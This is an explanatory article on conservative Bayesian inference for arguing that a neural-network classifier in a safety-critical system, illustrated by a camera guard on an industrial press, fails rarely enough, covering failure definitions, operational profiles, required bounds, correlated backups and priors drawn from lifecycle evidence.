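# Safety arguments for deep neural networks in critical systems: conservative Bayesian prediction of reliability from operational data and partial prior knowledge

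## What a reliability argument for a neural network has to show

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging whether a safety-critical system fails rarely enough. It combines the system's record of successes and failures, in operation or in realistic tests, with the few beliefs about the system that an assessor could justify before that record began. Researchers at City, University of London, and their collaborators developed the method for conventional software, such as the programs that shut down nuclear reactors. They extended it to self-driving vehicles in 2019 and to deep neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from examples, in 2020.

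Invanta, a maker of industrial safety equipment, states in *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) that its AI camera sensor stops a machine within milliseconds when it detects a person in a critical zone. The sensor holds a certificate for SIL 1, the lowest of the four safety integrity levels in the functional-safety standard EN 61508. Suppose the classifier in such a sensor is a neural network that labels each image "person" or "clear". If it returns "clear" while somebody has an arm in a press, the press keeps running. An assessor has to decide whether this will happen rarely enough for a factory to rely on the sensor.

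The assessor's decision rests on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Its writers break a top claim into smaller claims until each one rests on something a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or a proof. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a safety case for the machine-learning component of an emergency brake that reacts to pedestrians. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) supports one claim in such a case, that the network's chance of failing is no greater than a given number.

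### The failure probability and the doubt about it

A demand is an occasion on which the network must respond. For the press guard, the simplest choice of demand is one image to classify. The probability of failure on demand, or pfd, is the chance that the network fails on a randomly chosen demand. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, explain it as the value that the proportion of failures would approach if the system ran on more and more demands, selected as they would be in real use. Nobody can run an endless series of demands, so the true pfd remains unknown.

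The pfd depends on the network's operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the demands it meets in use. Suppose 97% of the guard's images are bright and 3% are dim, and the network fails on 2 in 10,000 of the bright images and 3 in 100 of the dim ones. Its pfd is then about 0.0011. If the factory adds a night shift and the share of dim images rises to 20%, the pfd rises to about 0.0062, even though the network hasn't changed.

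Machine-learning researchers have their own name for nearly the same quantity. The generalisation error is the probability of a wrong output on an input drawn from the operational profile. Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$G = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{f_N(x) \neq f(x)\}\; O_p(x)$$

where $f_N(x)$ is the network's label for input $x$, $f(x)$ is the true label, $O_p(x)$ is the probability of meeting $x$ in use, and the bold 1 equals one for a wrong label and zero for a right one. The generalisation error equals the pfd when every wrong output counts as a failure. A press guard that stops the press for nobody has produced a wrong output, but if only missed people count as failures, the pfd leaves the false alarms out.

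The failures of a neural network can be described by a probability, even though a network with fixed weights normally returns the same label every time it receives the same image. Nobody knows beforehand which inputs will make it fail, or when those inputs will turn up. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives this answer to software engineers who once objected to all talk of software reliability because programs are deterministic, and most of the field has since accepted it. The chance that a failure-causing input turns up on the next demand is the pfd. It is a fact about the world, and statisticians call this kind of uncertainty aleatory. They call the assessor's doubt about the size of the pfd epistemic uncertainty. More testing reduces that doubt but does not change the pfd.

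### How test results change a belief

Bayesian inference represents the assessor's doubt about the pfd as a probability distribution and revises it as results come in. For example, an assessor might think the guard's pfd is either 0.001 or 0.01, with even odds. These odds are the prior, the belief before the data. The network then classifies 500 images from the operational profile without a failure. The probability of such a run, called the likelihood, is $0.999^{500}$, about 0.61, if the pfd is 0.001, and $0.99^{500}$, about 0.0066, if it is 0.01. Bayes' theorem multiplies each prior probability by its likelihood and rescales the products to add up to one, which gives the posterior, the belief after the data.

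| Possible pfd | Prior | Likelihood of 500 successes | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.606 | 0.303 | 0.989 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0066 | 0.0033 | 0.011 |

The assessor can make more than one kind of claim from the posterior. The required bound, $p_{req}$, is the largest pfd that the system's safety requirement allows the network, here 0.001. Posterior confidence is the probability, given the data, that the pfd is at most $p_{req}$, and here it is 98.9%. Future reliability is the probability, given the data, that the next $t$ demands all succeed. For $t = 100$ it is only 90%, because even a network with a pfd of 0.001 has about a one in ten chance of failing at least once in 100 demands.

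In the table, the number of demands observed is $n = 500$ and the number of failures among them is $k = 0$. If one of the 500 images had produced a failure, the posterior confidence would have been 90%. The confidence also depends on the prior, and an assessor who had given the better value a prior probability of only 0.1 would have reached 91% after 500 successes.

### The cost of relying on tests alone

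An assessor who has no prior belief, or does not trust it, can reason from the tests alone. If the pfd were above 0.001, the chance of $n$ consecutive successes would be less than $0.999^n$, which falls below 1% at $n = 4{,}603$. After that many successes, either the network meets the bound or an event with a probability below 1% has occurred. Statisticians report this as 99% confidence. Bishop and colleagues quote 4,602 demands, the number a Bayesian calculation gives with a uniform prior, which makes every pfd between zero and one equally likely.

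Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that classical and Bayesian confidence have radically different meanings even when their values are equal. Classical confidence measures how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. Bayesian confidence is the probability that this particular system is good, and it depends on the prior.

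For a general bound $p$ the classical calculation gives

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{4.6}{p}$$

so the number of demands grows in inverse proportion to the bound. A bound of 0.0001 takes about 46,000 demands without a failure, and 0.00001 about 460,000. A camera takes that many pictures quickly, but frames taken a moment apart are close to copies of each other. If people enter the danger zone twenty times a day and each entry supplies one fresh demand, a single press needs about eight months for the bound of 0.001, a little over six years for 0.0001 and 63 years for 0.00001.

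All these numbers depend on demands being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each has the same chance of failure, unaffected by the outcomes of the others. Bishop and colleagues add two more conditions. The person or system checking the outputs must report every failure and raise no false alarms, and each test case must be as likely to occur in testing as in real use. An assessor is never quite sure that these conditions hold, and that doubt lowers the 99% by an amount that is hard to quantify.

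In 1993 two pairs of authors worked out what this arithmetic implies for the most demanding requirements, such as the limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour for critical systems in airliners. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a computer with a $10^{-9}$ probability of failing in a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of $10^{10}$ hours before failing, so testers with one copy should expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure, and testers with 10,000 copies should expect to wait 114 years.

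Butler and Finelli, of NASA, also examined the usual ways round the problem. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to an experimental program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before the predicted failure rate was low enough, and that the last of them alone would take some 340,000 years to appear. Another is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, a system that executes once a second fails with a probability of about $10^{-8}$ in an hour. Without independence, that probability could be as high as about $10^{-2}$. An experiment by Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, had already found far more coincident failures than independence predicts.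 There is no obvious reason to expect neural networks to fail more independently. Zhao and colleagues point out in their framework that a demand that is hard for one channel is likely to be hard for the other, and networks trained on similar images may well fail on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same limit by Bayesian reasoning. Starting from a prior chosen to express ignorance, they showed that after $n$ hours without failure, the chance of surviving $t$ more is $n/(n+t)$. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. To have a 50% chance of surviving another $10^9$ hours, it would first have to run for $10^9$ hours without failure.

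A strong prior could in principle shorten the test, but the conclusion would then depend mostly on the prior. In one of their examples, an assessor who can test for 1,000 hours and wants a median life of a million hours has to more or less believe in the million before testing starts. They also found it hard to justify such a belief from a good development process. If a method has succeeded in all $n$ earlier projects, the chance that it succeeds again is $(n+1)/(n+2)$ for somebody who starts from ignorance, or 92% after ten successes. Littlewood and Wright (1996), in *Reliability Prediction of a Software Product Using Testing Data from other Products*, modelled this kind of learning in more detail and also found that experience with earlier products raised confidence only modestly.

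The same arithmetic applies to a press guard, as it does to any system that an assessor observes from outside, including a neural network. But the extreme numbers come from extreme requirements and from systems that receive many inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that receives one input a day in service, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only about 1.3 years of testing for the $10^{-9}$ requirement. An image classifier is often closer to this case than a flight computer is, because a computer can process stored images much faster than people walk past the camera. The slow part is then collecting fresh images that follow the operational profile and labelling them correctly.

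### What a network lacks

Testing is seldom the only evidence that conventional software is reliable. Engineers write down what the program must do, and a reviewer can trace each requirement through the design to the code that implements it and the tests that exercise that code. Nobody can specify "recognise a person" in this way. The training images take the place of the specification, and Zhao and colleagues observe that a dataset is at best an incomplete description of the problem. A reviewer also cannot trace how the network handles someone crouching behind a pallet to particular weights.

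One substitute is to use verification tools, which can prove local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given image's pixels alters its label. Zhao and colleagues regard such proofs as support for low-level claims that cannot by themselves justify a claim about the safety of the whole system. Standards bodies have also begun to fill the gap. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts existing road-vehicle standards to AI components. But Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, still lists technical and legislative obstacles in a white paper on detecting people around industrial machines.

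Machine learning rules out most of the established ways of gaining assurance, which makes the operational record more important, as Zhao and colleagues argue in their vehicle study. Losing those methods also weakens the assessor's prior, which could have made a shorter record sufficient.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An ordinary Bayesian analysis also needs a complete prior, and its result can depend heavily on the details of that prior. In the two-value example, half the belief was at a pfd of 0.001 and half at 0.01, and 500 successes gave a posterior confidence of 98.9%. If the second half is at 0.002 instead, the same 500 successes give 62%. If it is very close to 0.001, the tests barely raise the confidence above the initial 50%. An assessor who believes only that there is an even chance of the pfd being 0.001 or less has no grounds for choosing among these priors.

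Expert judgement is unlikely to provide a sound prior. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) note in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that people judge probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and hardly ever learns the true probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a good one. A standard prior, such as the uniform, does not help much either. Zhao and colleagues warn in their neural-network framework that when the data contain few or no failures, the extra assumptions in such a prior can make the reliability prediction dangerously optimistic.

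CBI needs only partial prior knowledge from the assessor, in the form of a few statements about the pfd that are justified before the operational data are seen and do not fix a whole distribution. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those statements, and CBI takes the worst prediction that any of them gives after updating on the data. If that prediction is good enough, the assessor does not need to decide which prior was right. The prior that produces it, or the limit of a series of priors that approach it, is called the worst-case prior. It is the least favourable prior that the assessor's statements allow, not a description of what the assessor believes. The worst-case prior also depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the prior that is worst for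 posterior confidence generally differs from the one that is worst for future reliability.

The most common statement of partial knowledge uses two numbers. The engineering goal, ε, is the pfd the developers tried to achieve, usually well below the required bound. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability an assessor gives, before seeing the operational data, that the pfd is at most ε. For the press guard, the assessor might be 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0001 when the requirement is 0.001. Another kind of statement concerns fault-freeness, which means that the system has no fault that could cause a safety failure, so its pfd is exactly zero.

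The method goes back to a dispute in the early 1990s over the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. Its designers needed a pfd no worse than $10^{-4}$ from the software in the main protection system, and the industry's experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant showed that $10^{-3}$ would do. Some people reasoned, roughly, that because they were fairly confident of $10^{-4}$, they could claim $10^{-3}$ and treat it as certain. Bishop and colleagues derived the first CBI result by working out when that step is legitimate. On prior belief alone, it requires 99.91% confidence in $10^{-4}$. With a record of failure-free operation, the required confidence is much lower.

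Strigini and Povyakalo then worked out the conservative prediction for an assessor who has some confidence that a program is fault-free. Such confidence is appealing because somebody who is 90% sure that a program has no faults can be at least 90% sure that it will handle any number of demands without failing. This approach suits small programs that are simple enough for their designers to have got everything right, but it suits an image classifier much less well because people sometimes disagree about what an image shows.

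Early CBI results covered only systems that had never failed. Because AI systems do fail in operation, Zhao and colleagues extended the method to records with occasional failures, first in a 2019 conference paper on self-driving vehicles and then in an expanded 2020 study. They also concluded in the 2020 study that some reliability targets will remain too high to verify in practice, so the 1993 limits still apply. Salako and Muhammad published a general solution in 2025 that combines many of the separate results, and their 2026 study covers a classifier whose false alarms and misses are counted separately.

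The decisive step for neural networks was the framework Zhao and colleagues published in 2020. They proposed drawing the partial prior knowledge from how the network was built, trained and verified, then using operational data to strengthen or undermine it. Their numerical examples are illustrative and do not come from a case study of a real network, and they left the rigorous justification of θ as an open challenge.

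## Define failure, the operational profile and the required bound

A network has no definite pfd until somebody decides which outputs are failures, what counts as a demand and where the demands come from. In general,

$$\text{pfd} = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}\{\text{the output } f_N(x) \text{ is a failure on } x\}\; O_p(x)$$

where $O_p(x)$ is again the probability of meeting input $x$ in use. The pfd equals the generalisation error only if every wrong label is a failure, and real safety requirements seldom fit so neatly.

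### Which outputs are failures

Many of a classifier's wrong labels do no harm. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a traffic light classifier, where it treats labelling a red light green as a safety failure and other mistakes as a matter of performance. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) points out that a system can even be safe but unreliable, if it fails often but its design makes the failures harmless. For example, a press guard that stops the press at every shadow is unreliable but safe, unless the frequent stops lead operators to switch it off.

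A vision component can also fail when its label is correct. Dong and colleagues develop their argument for classification only, but they list localisation, detection timing and object tracking as further functions, each needing its own measure. A press guard that recognises an arm a second too late has labelled it correctly but has not kept it out of the press, so the guard's definition of failure needs a time limit.

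Failures also differ in their consequences, and a single pfd doesn't distinguish a crushed hand from a grazed one. An assessor can set a separate bound for each kind of failure, but only if the log records which kind occurred. Salako and Muhammad calculated in 2026 how a less detailed log affects an assessor who wants 95% confidence in a bound on all errors, false alarms and misses together. The missing detail makes no difference until the classifier makes an error. In one of their examples, after a single error, an assessor who knows its type needs about $10^{13}$ further successes to get back to 95%, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who doesn't know it. The better-informed assessor needs more successes because the prior beliefs allow for the possibility that a good classifier almost never makes that type of error, which makes one such error strong evidence that the classifier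 is bad. The assessor with the less detailed log reaches 95% sooner only by overlooking this possibility.

The formula for the generalisation error also assumes that every input has one true label. Zhao and colleagues note in their neural-network framework that people sometimes label the same image differently, which creates an error that no classifier can remove, called the Bayes error. Suppose annotators split evenly over one image in a thousand, perhaps because a sleeve is just visible at the edge of the frame, and one annotator, chosen at random, supplies the recorded label. Any network's output will then differ from the recorded label on half of those images, so its measured error can't fall below 0.0005 and it can never meet a bound of 0.0001.

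A rule based on physical facts settles some of these disputes. Salako and Muhammad ask for a rule that the assessor fixes in advance and applies without looking at the classifier's score. Their example is a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan. The right answer is "intervene" if following the plan would have broken a stated safety condition. But once the monitor has braked, nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so a safe stop doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Somebody has to reconstruct the other outcome from the recorded data, and the result depends on the model used. A rule for the press guard is easier to apply, because it could be "any part of a body inside the marked zone", checked with another sensor. If a case is still in doubt and the network answered "clear", a cautious assessor counts it as a failure.

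### What counts as a demand

For the press guard, the assessor should treat each entry into the press as one demand, rather than each image, and count failed entries. Somebody who reaches into the press appears in several frames, and if the guard stops the press at the first frame labelled "person", it fails only if the network misses the person in every frame that arrives in time. Say that three frames arrive in time and the network misses a person in one frame out of ten. If the misses are independent, the guard fails on one entry in a thousand. If they all come from grey gloves that blend into the machine, the network misses all three frames together and the guard fails on one entry in ten. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so it doesn't determine how often the guard fails.

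Other assessments choose their units similarly. Salako and Muhammad count each classifier decision, rather than each sample from a camera or other sensor, as one demand. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), a study of self-driving vehicles, counts whole scenarios completed without failure. For software with memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues allow the input to be an entire sequence of interactions, because success may depend on earlier ones.

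The unit also changes what a published error rate means. If one image in 200 shows a person and the network misses the person in 2% of those images, it misses a person in 0.01% of all images. The second rate is 200 times lower only because the press area is usually empty.

The operational profile must describe the same unit. If a demand is an entry, the profile is a distribution over entries, including the workers, clothing, lighting and movements that the guard will encounter. It must also specify which machines it covers. Suppose a hundred presses have equal traffic, and the guard has a pfd of 0.0005 on 99 of them and 0.05 on the last, which stands beside a bright window. The average is just under 0.001, so the guard meets a bound of 0.001 across the factory, while workers at the last press face fifty times that risk. A claim for each press, or each type of installation, would reveal the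 difference. Salako and Muhammad restrict their claim to an "operational slice", for instance a city junction with traffic lights, on a dry day, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with one version of the software.

### Per demand, per hour or per mile

For a system that acts only on demand, engineers normally use the probability of failure on demand (pfd). Zhao and colleagues give the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant as an example. For a system that controls a process continuously, such as flight software, engineers use a failure rate per unit of time. The press guard's camera runs continuously, but its safety function is on-demand because it matters only when somebody enters the zone.

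A self-driving car's operation does not divide obviously into separate demands, and public statistics on human drivers are given as deaths per mile. In their vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues therefore treat each mile as a trial with a constant probability of a fatal accident. They defend this assumption as a first approximation for a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions.

Multiplying a pfd by the frequency of demands gives a failure rate. With a pfd of 0.001 and twenty entries a day, the guard misses somebody about once every 50 days. With one entry a month, it misses somebody about once every 83 years. A pfd is convenient when the same network is used at sites with different traffic, but judging whether 0.001 is good enough requires knowing how often people enter and what happens when the guard misses them. Salako and Muhammad concede that their examples do not yet link a classifier's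 error probability to risk per hour or mile.

### From tolerable harm to a required bound

Setting the required bound, $p_{req}$, starts with deciding how much harm from the whole system is tolerable. Dong and colleagues wrote that there was not yet an accepted way to decide this for systems that learn, so they collected principles from established industries. Comparing the system with people seemed most promising to them. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013, and Zhao and colleagues use a goal one hundred times stricter in their vehicle study. This approach needs data on human performance, and Dong and colleagues found too little on divers and remote operators to set a target for an underwater inspection robot. They urged the industry to start collecting it.

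French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. For the press guard, the existing system might be a light curtain, which stops the press when something interrupts its row of beams.

Under the British principle "as low as reasonably practicable", risk must be reduced until reducing it further would take unreasonable cost or effort. The principle doesn't set a numerical bound by itself, and meeting such a bound may not be enough to satisfy it. For example, a factory might have to add a cheap second sensor even though its guard already meets the bound.

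Minimum endogenous mortality uses the lowest natural death rate of any group as its reference point, and a new system must not add significantly to that group's risk. If that rate were 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, and a regulator let one new system add a twentieth of it, the system's limit would be 1 additional death per 100,000 people a year.

Dong and colleagues then divide the system target among components. They start from properties that matter to the people involved, which for the underwater robot include avoiding collisions and keeping a safe distance from pipes and cables. In a hazard and operability study, a team considers what would happen if each item of data passed between components were late, wrong or missing. For instance, a wrong value from the object detector can lead to erratic navigation and a collision. The team writes each hazard as a chain of events and joins the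 chains into a fault tree, a diagram whose logic gates show which combinations of component failures cause the accident at the top. The team calculates the probability of the accident from the probabilities it assigns to the component failures, and adjusts those until the accident is rare enough and each component's failure probability looks achievable. The failure probability assigned to the network becomes its required bound. Dong and colleagues show part of such a tree for the robot but give no numbers for it.

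For the press guard, the numbers might run as follows. People enter the zone 5,000 times a year, and on 2% of those occasions the press is closing. A light curtain backs up the network and fails to stop the press on 1% of the entries that the network misses. If the network is no more likely to miss people while the press is closing, the expected number of injuries per press per year is

$$5{,}000 \times 0.02 \times \text{pfd} \times 0.01 = \text{pfd}$$

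so a target of one injury per thousand press-years gives $p_{req} = 0.001$. The division isn't unique. With a curtain that failed on only 0.1% of the entries that the network misses, a pfd of 0.01 would do.

### Why a backup does not multiply the safety

The 1% for the light curtain applies to entries the network has already missed. A test on ordinary entries measures a different quantity, and the two can differ greatly.

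Suppose that the backup is a second image classifier and that 1% of demands are hard, for example because the light is poor. Each classifier fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others, so each has a pfd of 0.001. Even if the two fail independently on each hard demand, the probability that both fail is $0.01 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$, a hundred times higher than the one in a million given by multiplying their pfds. Multiplying gives too low a figure because the main classifier fails only on hard demands, and on those the backup's chance of failing is 10% instead of 0.1%.

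In general, let $\varphi_A(x)$ and $\varphi_B(x)$ be the probabilities that channels A and B fail on demand $x$. If nothing else links their failures,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \text{pfd}_A \times \text{pfd}_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\varphi_A, \varphi_B)$$

where the covariance, taken over the operational profile, is positive when the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be hard for the other. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly the whole answer. A light curtain doesn't depend on the contrast between a sleeve and the floor, so its covariance with the network should be smaller, but the assessor still needs evidence of that. Dividing a target between two channels remained an open problem in Zhao and colleagues' framework because of such dependence.

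Improving the network can also make the backup appear less reliable. Zhao and colleagues explain in their vehicle study that a safety subsystem's chance of success depends on which situations the learned component's failures create, and these change as the component evolves. Suppose a network has a pfd of 0.002, with half its failures on demands that the backup always handles and half on demands where the backup fails one time in ten. If retraining removes all the failures that the backup always handles, the network's pfd halves, but the probability that both fail stays at 0.0001. The backup now fails on 10% of the network's failures instead of 5%.

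An assessor can avoid the division by testing both channels as one system on the same demands and counting only joint failures. This requires a longer test, because the bound for the pair is stricter than the bound for one channel. Without such data, the only upper bound on the pair's pfd that always holds is the smaller of the two channels' pfds.

A simple backup that may be fault-free is another option. Whether it contains a fault doesn't vary from one demand to the next, so a hard demand can't make a fault-free backup fail. If the network's pfd is 0.001 and the backup has a 5% chance of containing any dangerous fault, the probability that both fail on a random demand is at most 0.00005. This favours a backup that doesn't rely on machine learning, since engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

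### Choosing what to claim

Once the assessor has defined the failures, demands and bound, they can choose among three claims. The table gives the value of each claim after 500 successes in the earlier example, where the pfd is either 0.001 or 0.01.

| Claim | Definition | Value in the example | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected pfd | $\mathbb{E}[\text{pfd} \mid \text{data}]$ | 0.0011 | Estimating average harm or comparing designs |
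| Posterior confidence | $\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq p_{req} \mid \text{data})$ | 98.9% for a bound of 0.001 | Accepting or rejecting against a fixed requirement |
| Future reliability | $\mathbb{E}[(1-\text{pfd})^t \mid \text{data}]$ | 90% for the next 100 demands | Permitting a limited period of use |

The expected pfd is the probability that the next demand fails, averaged over the assessor's uncertainty about the pfd. It is suitable for calculating injuries per year, where harm is proportional to the pfd. The figure of 99.91% that Bishop and colleagues derived for the Sizewell B question applies to a claim about the expected pfd. If the assessor is 99.91% sure that the pfd is at most $10^{-4}$, and the software could otherwise fail on every demand, the expected pfd is at most $0.9991 \times 0.0001 + 0.0009 \times 1$, just under $10^{-3}$.

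Posterior confidence suits a requirement that sets a limit, as the safety integrity levels do, but it ignores how far the pfd might exceed that limit. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the pfd is 0.001, which meets the bound. If the remaining 1% of the belief is at 0.002, the expected pfd is 0.00101. If it is at 0.1, the expected pfd is 0.00199, nearly twice as high, although confidence in the bound is still 99%.

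Future reliability is closest to the American standard definition of software reliability, which is the probability of running without failure for a specified time in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues adopt this definition. Future reliability is useful when nobody can gather enough evidence for a system's whole life. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) treats a complete flight as one demand. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, while tests before certification might provide only a thousand. The regulator could instead ask for enough confidence in a small fleet's first six months of operation, then use those flights as evidence for the next six months with a larger fleet. Zhao and colleagues likewise expect claims about finite periods to better support introducing self-driving cars in stages.

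Salako and Muhammad (2025) have the assessor accept the software if the worst-case probability of $t$ successes is at least an agreed minimum, and otherwise reject it. This test is appropriate when a single failure is unacceptable. For less critical uses, they also give a version that allows a limited number of failures. A missed entry is tolerable for the press guard if the light curtain catches it, so a claim of no misses would be the wrong test. In the example, the network has less than a 1% chance of handling a year's 5,000 entries without a miss, despite 98.9% confidence that it meets its bound.

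The assessor must choose the claim before looking for the worst-case prior. Zhao and colleagues warn in their vehicle study that using the worst-case prior for a different claim always gives an optimistic result. For example, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the guard's pfd is at most 0.0001 and has seen 2,000 successes. The prior that gives the highest expected pfd puts the other 10% at about 0.0006. This is within the bound of 0.001, so that prior would give 100% confidence in the bound. The prior that gives the lowest confidence puts the 10% just above 0.001, and the confidence is then 98.2%.

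## Turn lifecycle evidence into partial prior knowledge

Before the operational record begins, the assessor must state what the evidence from building and checking the network justifies believing about its pfd. The belief can be modest, as in an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), where an assessor is 90% confident that a robot in a certain unsafe state has less than a 0.001 chance of failing catastrophically. Zhao and colleagues list four typical forms of partial prior knowledge in their neural-network framework, shown here with illustrative figures for the press guard.

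| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the mean | $\mathbb{E}[\text{pfd}] \leq m$ | The expected pfd is at most 0.0001 |
| Confidence bound | $\Pr(\text{pfd} \leq \varepsilon) = \theta$ | The assessor is 90% sure that the pfd is at most 0.0001 |
| Probability of fault-freeness | $\Pr(\text{pfd} = 0) = \theta$ | The assessor is 50% sure that the guard will never miss anybody |
| Expected chance of passing tests | $\mathbb{E}[(1-\text{pfd})^n] \geq \gamma$ | The guard has at least a 95% chance of passing 500 tests |

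In the last row, $n$ counts tests that nobody has run yet.

Some of these statements imply others. If the mean is at most 0.0001, the assessor must be at least 90% confident that the pfd is no more than 0.001, because putting more than 10% of the belief above 0.001 would push the mean over 0.0001. But an assessor who is 90% confident that the pfd is no more than 0.0001 could still have a mean of about 0.1, since the other 10% of the belief might be that the guard fails every time. A 95% chance of passing 500 tests implies about 87% confidence that the pfd is no more than 0.001.

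Confidence in fault-freeness is the most useful of the four over a long operating life. Strigini and Povyakalo point out that it also carries over to a new operating environment if the range of demands and the required responses stay the same. The other three statements hold only for one operational profile.

An assessor can combine several statements. Each one rules out some priors, so the worst-case prediction improves or stays the same. Salako and Muhammad published a general solution in 2025 that lets the assessor assign probabilities to any number of pfd intervals. As the intervals become narrower, the prediction approaches that of an ordinary Bayesian analysis with a complete prior.

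Once the network has failed, the assessor also needs to state that its pfd is not zero or arbitrarily close to it. If the assessor's only belief is 90% confidence in a pfd of at most 0.0001, the prior could put that whole 90% at exactly zero. A failure is impossible at a pfd of zero, so a single one eliminates the 90% and leaves only the 10% above 0.0001, which could lie anywhere up to 1. The worst-case future reliability is then zero, however many successes the guard has had. Admitting that the guard is imperfect helps its case, because one failure then no longer rules out a good guard.

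In their vehicle study, Zhao and colleagues suggest a lower limit of about $10^{-15}$ fatal accidents per mile, since a tyre can burst on a motorway even if the software is perfect. For classifiers, Salako and Muhammad use benchmarks to inform the limit, including one evaluation in which 16 leading pedestrian detectors all made errors across six datasets. If an assessor can't rule out lower values, they advise reducing the limit, to zero if necessary, and checking whether the conclusion changes.

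### Where a network's errors come from

To connect these statements with the work of building a network, Zhao and colleagues split its generalisation error into three parts:

$$G = \underbrace{(G - G_{\text{arch}})}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{arch}} - G^{*})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^{*}}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Here $G_{\text{arch}}$ is the lowest error that any network of the chosen architecture could achieve, and $G^{*}$ is the lowest that any classifier could. Suppose a trained network mislabels 20 images in 10,000, the best network of its architecture would mislabel 8, and the best possible classifier would still disagree with the recorded labels on 5 because some images are ambiguous. The estimation error is then 0.0012, the approximation error 0.0003 and the Bayes error 0.0005.

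The team estimates the Bayes error, usually implicitly, while deciding whether the problem needs machine learning and preparing the dataset. The number and kind of layers it chooses determine the approximation error, and training reduces the estimation error. Verification and testing then provide evidence about the trained network's total error, and monitoring in use checks whether the assumptions behind that evidence still hold.

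This division helps a reviewer see which activity addresses which weakness, but it doesn't provide a value for ε or θ. A labelled test set estimates the total error, and nobody can observe the best possible network of a given architecture. The stages also overlap, since a team that collects too few images of gloved hands increases the estimation error before training starts. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that most lifecycle activities still have no quantitative link to the generalisation error. They expect that expert judgement and records of similarly developed networks will have to fill this gap.

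They also compare the aim of this work with that of conventional software assurance. Software assurance researchers John Rushby and Bev Littlewood argued that its reviews and proofs are best understood as evidence that a program may be perfect. In the framework, the lifecycle activities are likewise attempts to reduce the estimation and approximation errors to zero. An assessor might then have some confidence that both are zero, which leaves only the Bayes error.

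The comparison fails if the Bayes error is above zero and every wrong label is a failure. The pfd can't then be zero, so the assessor can't use the fault-freeness form. A belief in perfect training supports at most $\Pr(\text{pfd} = G^{*}) = \theta$, which is much weaker over a long period. For example, 90% confidence in fault-freeness gives the guard at least a 90% chance of handling 5,000 demands without failure, but 90% confidence that its pfd equals a Bayes error of 0.0005 guarantees a chance of only about 7%.

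A narrower definition of failure can make a pfd of zero possible again. If only missed people count as failures, a press guard that answers "person" to every image never fails, whatever the Bayes error, but the press never runs. A more practical guard could answer "person" whenever an image was ambiguous, but the assessor would still need evidence that it recognises every ambiguous image. The framework cites research on finding globally optimal networks, but that work concerns error on the training images, and a network can label all of those correctly and still fail on new ones.

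Strigini and Povyakalo's "quasi-fault-freeness" is a better model for neural networks. They observe that even a program with a long, clean history is never known to be free of faults, so they replace the pfd of zero with a small positive value. This value must be small relative to the number of demands, about 0.00001 for a 95% chance of handling 5,000 demands without failure. For a neural network, this amounts to a confidence bound with a very demanding ε.

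### From robustness proofs to a confidence bound

The framework includes one worked-out method for deriving a confidence bound from lifecycle evidence. The method uses proofs of local robustness, each covering every input within a distance $d$ of a chosen input.

Imagine a network whose input is a single number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely in use. A tool verifies the network within 0.02 of each of 24 inputs. If these regions don't overlap or extend past the ends of the line, each is 0.04 long and together they cover 96% of it. Suppose also that the network labels the 24 inputs correctly, and that every other point in a region has the same true label as the input at its centre. The network can then fail only on the uncovered 4%, so its pfd is at most 0.04. In general,

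$$\text{pfd} \leq \varepsilon = 1 - O_p(\text{verified regions})$$

where $O_p$ is the probability that an input in use falls inside one of the regions.

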